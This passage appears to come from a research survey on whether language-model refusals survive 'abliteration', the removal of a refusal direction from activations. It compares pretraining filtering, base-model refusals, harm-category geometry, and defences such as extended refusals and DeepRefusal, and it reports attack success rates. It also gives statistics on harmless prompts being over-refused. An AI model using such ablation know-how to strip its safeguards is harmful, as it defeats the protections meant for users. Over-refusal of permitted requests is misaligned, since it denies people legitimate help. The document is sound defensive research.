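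All the models then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples, and afterwards they complied with almost no harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so Maini and colleagues tested how well the refusals lasted by fine-tuning the models on school maths problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

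| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The increase is only five points and needs confirming with another training run, but it gives no reason to think that filtering alone makes refusals last. The tags also allow a decoding method that avoids continuations likely to contain them, which may account for part of the final drop.

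Maths fine-tuning is a different test from ablation. Agnihotri and colleagues ablated six of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, along with the ordinary SmolLM2 model of the same size and three larger models. They gave each model the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after. The results for the small models were:

| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
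| Ordinary SmolLM2 | Fell sharply |
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell from the highest starting rate, with many refusals lost |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus tags | Fell slightly |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus refusals | Fell less than without the refusals |
| All of these together | Fell least, with most prompts still refused |

Combining several kinds of safety data therefore seems to protect refusals better than filtering or rewriting alone. The model trained on safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward.

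Agnihotri and colleagues also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but their experiment doesn't test this. Of the six models, every one trained on refusal conversations was also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and adding refusals to that text helped.

The results are not split by harm category, so they are evidence only about which training makes refusals survive in general. They are also imprecise, since with 50 prompts a measured refusal rate of 80% has a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. The models also differed in more than pretraining, because Maini and colleagues added tagged examples to the instruction tuning of the models that had seen tags in pretraining.

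The choice of direction is a more serious problem. By their own description, Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted each group's average from its activations, combined the groups and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations varied most. They used this instead of the difference in means. Suppose the harmful activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The difference in means is (10, 0). Subtracting each group's average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both groups. The first principal component is then (0, 1), which is at right angles to the difference in means, so ablating it would leave the difference between the groups unchanged.

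Several models lost many refusals, so the ablated directions must have been related to refusal. In a model that lost few, however, the edit may have missed the refusal direction. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, lost none. Hadetskyi and colleagues also found almost no drop in that model's refusals when they used a different direction, so its result is less likely to be an artifact of the method.

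### Where refusal comes from

Fine-tuning might strengthen a way of refusing that the model learned in pretraining, or it might build a new one. In that case, the older one could still produce some refusals after ablation.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave the 100 JailbreakBench requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction affected refusal in both versions. Adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse more, and ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

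The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more, but ablating it did not stop the model's refusals. In Vicuna, the chat model built from it, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with one from the base model. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, and adding its own direction often made it claim that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out.

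Base models may have learned these refusals from their training data. Commenters on the post note that the developers of Qwen 2 used earlier Qwen models to generate some of its pretraining text, and suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. Conversations copied from ChatGPT could also have taught base models to refuse. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, so it must have learned to refuse from something else, perhaps people online saying that they can't help. How often a base model refuses also depends on the prompt. In a test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them with Vicuna's system prompt.

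Reblitz-Richardson found much less continuity in OLMo-3-7B. The base model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's. This is about twice 0.070, the upper end of what chance would produce, so the two directions are somewhat related, but ablating the base direction would leave 99% of the chat direction's length. More pretraining did not bring the two directions closer. Across 13 late checkpoints, the base direction settled into its final form, but its cosine with the chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

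The model's representation of moral content, in contrast, formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine with its form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and this rose to 0.999. Reblitz-Richardson compares this 0.999 with the 0.155 for refusal, which exaggerates the contrast because 0.999 describes change within pretraining, while 0.155 describes change between the base and chat models. The cosine for moral content between those two models was about 0.757. This is still much higher than 0.155, which supports the conclusion that fine-tuning built most of OLMo's refusal direction.

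Both accounts can be true, because they concern different models and different measurements. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a direction changes behaviour, whereas Reblitz-Richardson measured the angle between two directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.155, adding enough of one could still cause refusal, since a vector of length 20 along it would add 3.1 along the other. Ablating it, however, would barely affect the other. LLaMA 1 shows roughly this pattern, so it may resemble OLMo more than it resembles Gemma or Qwen. A direct check would be to ablate the chat model's direction in the OLMo base model and see whether the base model stops refusing.

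Refusals left over from pretraining could explain why a category stays refused, but only if they still work in the chat model. There is little sign of this in OLMo. Its refusal directions from pretraining and chat training are nearly at right angles, yet it kept none of its refusals after Reblitz-Richardson removed the chat direction from the weights of one layer. Another model could be different, particularly if its pretraining text contained many refusals on one subject.

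### Harm categories during training

In a June 2026 technical report, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven harm categories across 39 checkpoints of the same OLMo model, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. For each category, they computed the difference in mean activations between 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 everyday Alpaca prompts, always at the same middle layer.

Within the first few thousand training steps, each category's direction reached a cosine similarity with the general harm direction that then changed little. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, and financial and drug-related crime mostly did too. Discrimination was further away, and hate speech and especially privacy were outliers.

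The largest later shift came at supervised fine-tuning, affected every category, and lasted through the remaining stages. Hate speech and privacy also moved somewhat closer to general harm at this stage but remained separate from it. This should make their refusals easier to remove with a general direction, because ablating a direction removes more of a vector that lies closer to it.

Results from other models do not support the idea that distance from general harm determines which refusals survive. That idea predicts that privacy should be among the most resistant categories in OLMo, which no one has tested. Joad and colleagues found that hate-speech refusals almost disappeared in three models. Kimi K2 lost more of its privacy refusals than of any other category except cybersecurity, though its edit used a cybersecurity direction.

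Some of the geometry may come from the wording of the prompts. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even in the untrained network, which had not learned what the prompts meant. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, some early AUROC scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. Privacy's unusual position could therefore partly reflect how the dataset's privacy prompts are written.

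Steering gave better evidence that the directions matter. Directions from checkpoints at about 100,000 steps or later changed how often the finished model refused, and directions from the fine-tuned checkpoints did so much more strongly. Adding them raised the refusal rate from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases, but subtracting them lowered it only modestly, so the model's refusals evidently depend on more than these harmfulness directions.

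These findings also fit the weak link that Reblitz-Richardson found between the base and chat refusal directions. The simplest explanation for both is that OLMo learned in pretraining to represent different kinds of harm as distinct, and that fine-tuning taught it to refuse and determined which of those distinctions affect refusal.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

A developer can also remove a subject from the pretraining data. This takes away knowledge of the subject but does not teach the model to refuse questions about it.

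*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. It tests them on general knowledge and on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology. A good filter lowers the WMDP-Bio score without lowering the general knowledge scores. Filtering in several stages usually preserved more general knowledge than filtering in one stage, but it lowered WMDP-Bio scores slightly less.

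Neither kind of score measures willingness to answer. After ablation, a filtered model may agree to help with dangerous biology but give a useless answer. A judge that looks for harmful content would count that answer as safe, even though the model no longer refuses. An auditor can detect this by testing the ablated model with factual questions on the subject.

Filtering pretraining data might weaken refusal, judging by the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on safe text. But their filter removed every kind of harmful text. If a developer removed only dangerous biology, the model could still learn what harm is from other harmful text.

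Pretraining data filtering and safety training work well together. The most tamper-resistant model released with *Deep Ignorance* combines strong filtering with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that lead to harmful output. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance.

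### Fine-tuning that makes refusal survive ablation

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They therefore fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer answers, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They added 5,711 harmless examples to preserve the models' other abilities. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions before and after ablation.

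| Model | Original chat model | After training on extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The researchers computed new directions for each retrained model, so an outdated direction cannot explain the result. It is less clear whether the longer wording was responsible, because the retrained models were compared with the original chat models, which were not trained on the additional 10,000 examples. A fairer control would be to train on the same prompts with short refusals.

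The judge may also have raised the refusal scores. It labelled responses as safe or unsafe, so a neutral overview with no refusal after it could count as a refusal. A second safety classifier gave similar rates, but it could make the same mistake. Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. In the retrained Llama 2, the share of coherent responses fell from 100% to 89.1%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8. The original model stayed fully coherent and lost less than a point on the test.

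A second approach ablates the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, call their version DeepRefusal. At randomly chosen layers and token positions, they replace the activation x with

x' = x − qm(x·r̂)r̂

where q is 1 if the layer is selected and m is 1 if the position is selected, and both are otherwise 0. This is the ordinary ablation formula, switched on and off at random. Some training responses also begin with harmful text, which teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer.

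The researchers also trained copies of each model on the same examples without ablation, a control that the extended-refusal study lacks. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after they later ablated each model's own refusal direction.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with harmful openings | The same, with ablation during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
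| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

More refusal examples made little difference in Llama 3 and Gemma, whereas ablating the refusal direction during training almost eliminated the attack's success. This is strong evidence that the way a model learns to refuse affects whether its refusals survive. The researchers recomputed the direction from the retrained model before ablating it, so the model had not simply moved its refusals to a new direction that the standard estimate could find. The method worked less well on Llama 2, which still answered more than a third of the requests.

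The protection made Llama 3 more cautious about harmless requests. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose with the probability of ablation during training:

| Probability of ablation | Attack success after ablation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

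Almost all of the benefit appeared between 0.3 and 0.5. At a setting of 0.5, the result is 3.3% here and 0.2% in the main results, a small discrepancy that doesn't change the pattern.

Other versions of this idea have had mixed results. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) recomputes the direction every few training steps. According to Young, this cut the success of ablation attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. But when Xie, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, 75.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% when they kept it fixed. The studies differ in other ways, so it is unclear whether recomputing the direction is better than keeping it fixed.

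*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports smaller gains from simulating ablation in training. Attack success fell from 93% to 49% in a model with no other defence, and from 80% to 64% and from 76% to 55% in models that already had a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Defences designed only against harmful fine-tuning gave little protection. Young cites success rates of 79% to 98% against them on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 99% for the undefended model.

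The high refusal rates in these tests also depend on which direction the researchers removed. *INSEP* (2026) argues that most of these defences leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the activations, so estimating the direction again may still produce one whose removal stops the refusals. A refusal rate above 90% after one ablation therefore does not prove that the refusals would survive every other ablation.

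These experiments suggest how training could produce differences between categories. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests about self-harm with long, sympathetic explanations and requests about malware with one stock sentence. If extended refusals are harder to remove, the model would still refuse self-harm requests more often, even if both categories had the same number of training examples. The 550 questions that Abu Shairah and colleagues used already have category labels, so splitting their results by category would be an easy first check.

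### Training method and the 24 models

Hadetskyi and colleagues report that training method was the strongest single predictor of how far refusals fell in their 24 models. The median drop was about 30 points for models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference tuning, either alone or with a related method. They report drops of 5 to 8 points for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another, and less than 1 point for the two Mistral models, whose training method is undisclosed.

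The paper also sorts the models into three classes by how strongly they responded to the edit. Counting its list of models by method gives:

| Training method | Developer | High | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, alone or with a related method | Microsoft, Allen AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO (another reinforcement-learning method) and DPO | Meta | 3 | 2 | 1 |
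| Google's own combination | Google | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | Alibaba | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Zhipu | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Undisclosed | Mistral | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Training method overlaps almost completely with developer here. Every GRPO model is a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and every model trained with PPO and DPO is a Llama from Meta. Other differences between the two developers, such as their choice of safety data or pretraining text, could produce the same pattern. Only two of the seven rows include more than one developer, and those two rows contain six models in total.

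The exceptions are also large. Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 points, more than the median for DPO and far outside the range given for GRPO. Llama-4-Scout was resistant, but three other Llama models listed with the same training method were highly susceptible. Those three are the smallest of the six Llama models, so size or generation may matter more than training method within this family.

Two developers can both use DPO but with very different numbers of refusal examples, or with different wording, and these differences could also affect the result. The reported link is therefore weak evidence that one method makes refusals survive better than another. It also covers only the overall drop in each model, so it cannot explain differences between categories.

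*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) allows a better comparison because it applies three methods to the same base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with matched settings. The methods are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and a preference method. This separates the effect of the method from the effect of the developer. The preference method needs pairs of responses, so its data still differ somewhat from the data for the other two.

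### The missing experiment

To find out whether training explains a surviving category, a researcher would have to change how training treats that category while keeping everything else the same. The separate stages need separate tests:

| Stage | What to vary for one category | What to keep constant |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Amount of text on the subject, and how much of it contains refusals | Total amount of text |
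| Supervised fine-tuning | Number of refusal examples | Total number of refusals |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Short or extended refusals | Number of examples per category |
| Preference tuning or reinforcement learning | Share of training prompts on the subject | Total number of prompts |

After each change, the researcher would ablate the refusal direction and measure retention in every category. The contrast set should stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a change in retention could come from a direction computed on different prompts instead of from the training.

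An especially informative experiment would train one model to give extended refusals for fraud and short ones for hate speech, and a second model to do the reverse. The table gives invented retention rates for two possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Category | Extended for fraud, short for hate speech | Short for fraud, extended for hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style decides | Fraud | 80% | 20% |
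| | Hate speech | 20% | 80% |
| Subject decides | Fraud | 60% | 60% |
| | Hate speech | 20% | 20% |

In the first outcome, refusals survive better in whichever category has the extended refusals. In the second, refusals of fraud requests survive better in both models, so the style of refusal cannot be the reason.

With 100 originally refused prompts in each category, a difference between 50% and 30% retention would be about three times its standard error. The researcher would still need several training runs for each condition, because both the training and the edit vary with the random seed.

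The fine-tuning tests need little computing power. Xie, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models in about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Varying pretraining takes much more computing power, even at 1.7 billion parameters. Agnihotri and colleagues left open questions about the amount and placement of refusal training because answering them would take new checkpoints and substantial computing power.

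If more training examples of a category did make its refusals survive removal of the shared refusal direction, it would take a further measurement to show how. The extra examples could give the category a larger component along that direction, create a separate signal, or strengthen a backup mechanism. A larger component would protect the category only against partial removal of the direction.
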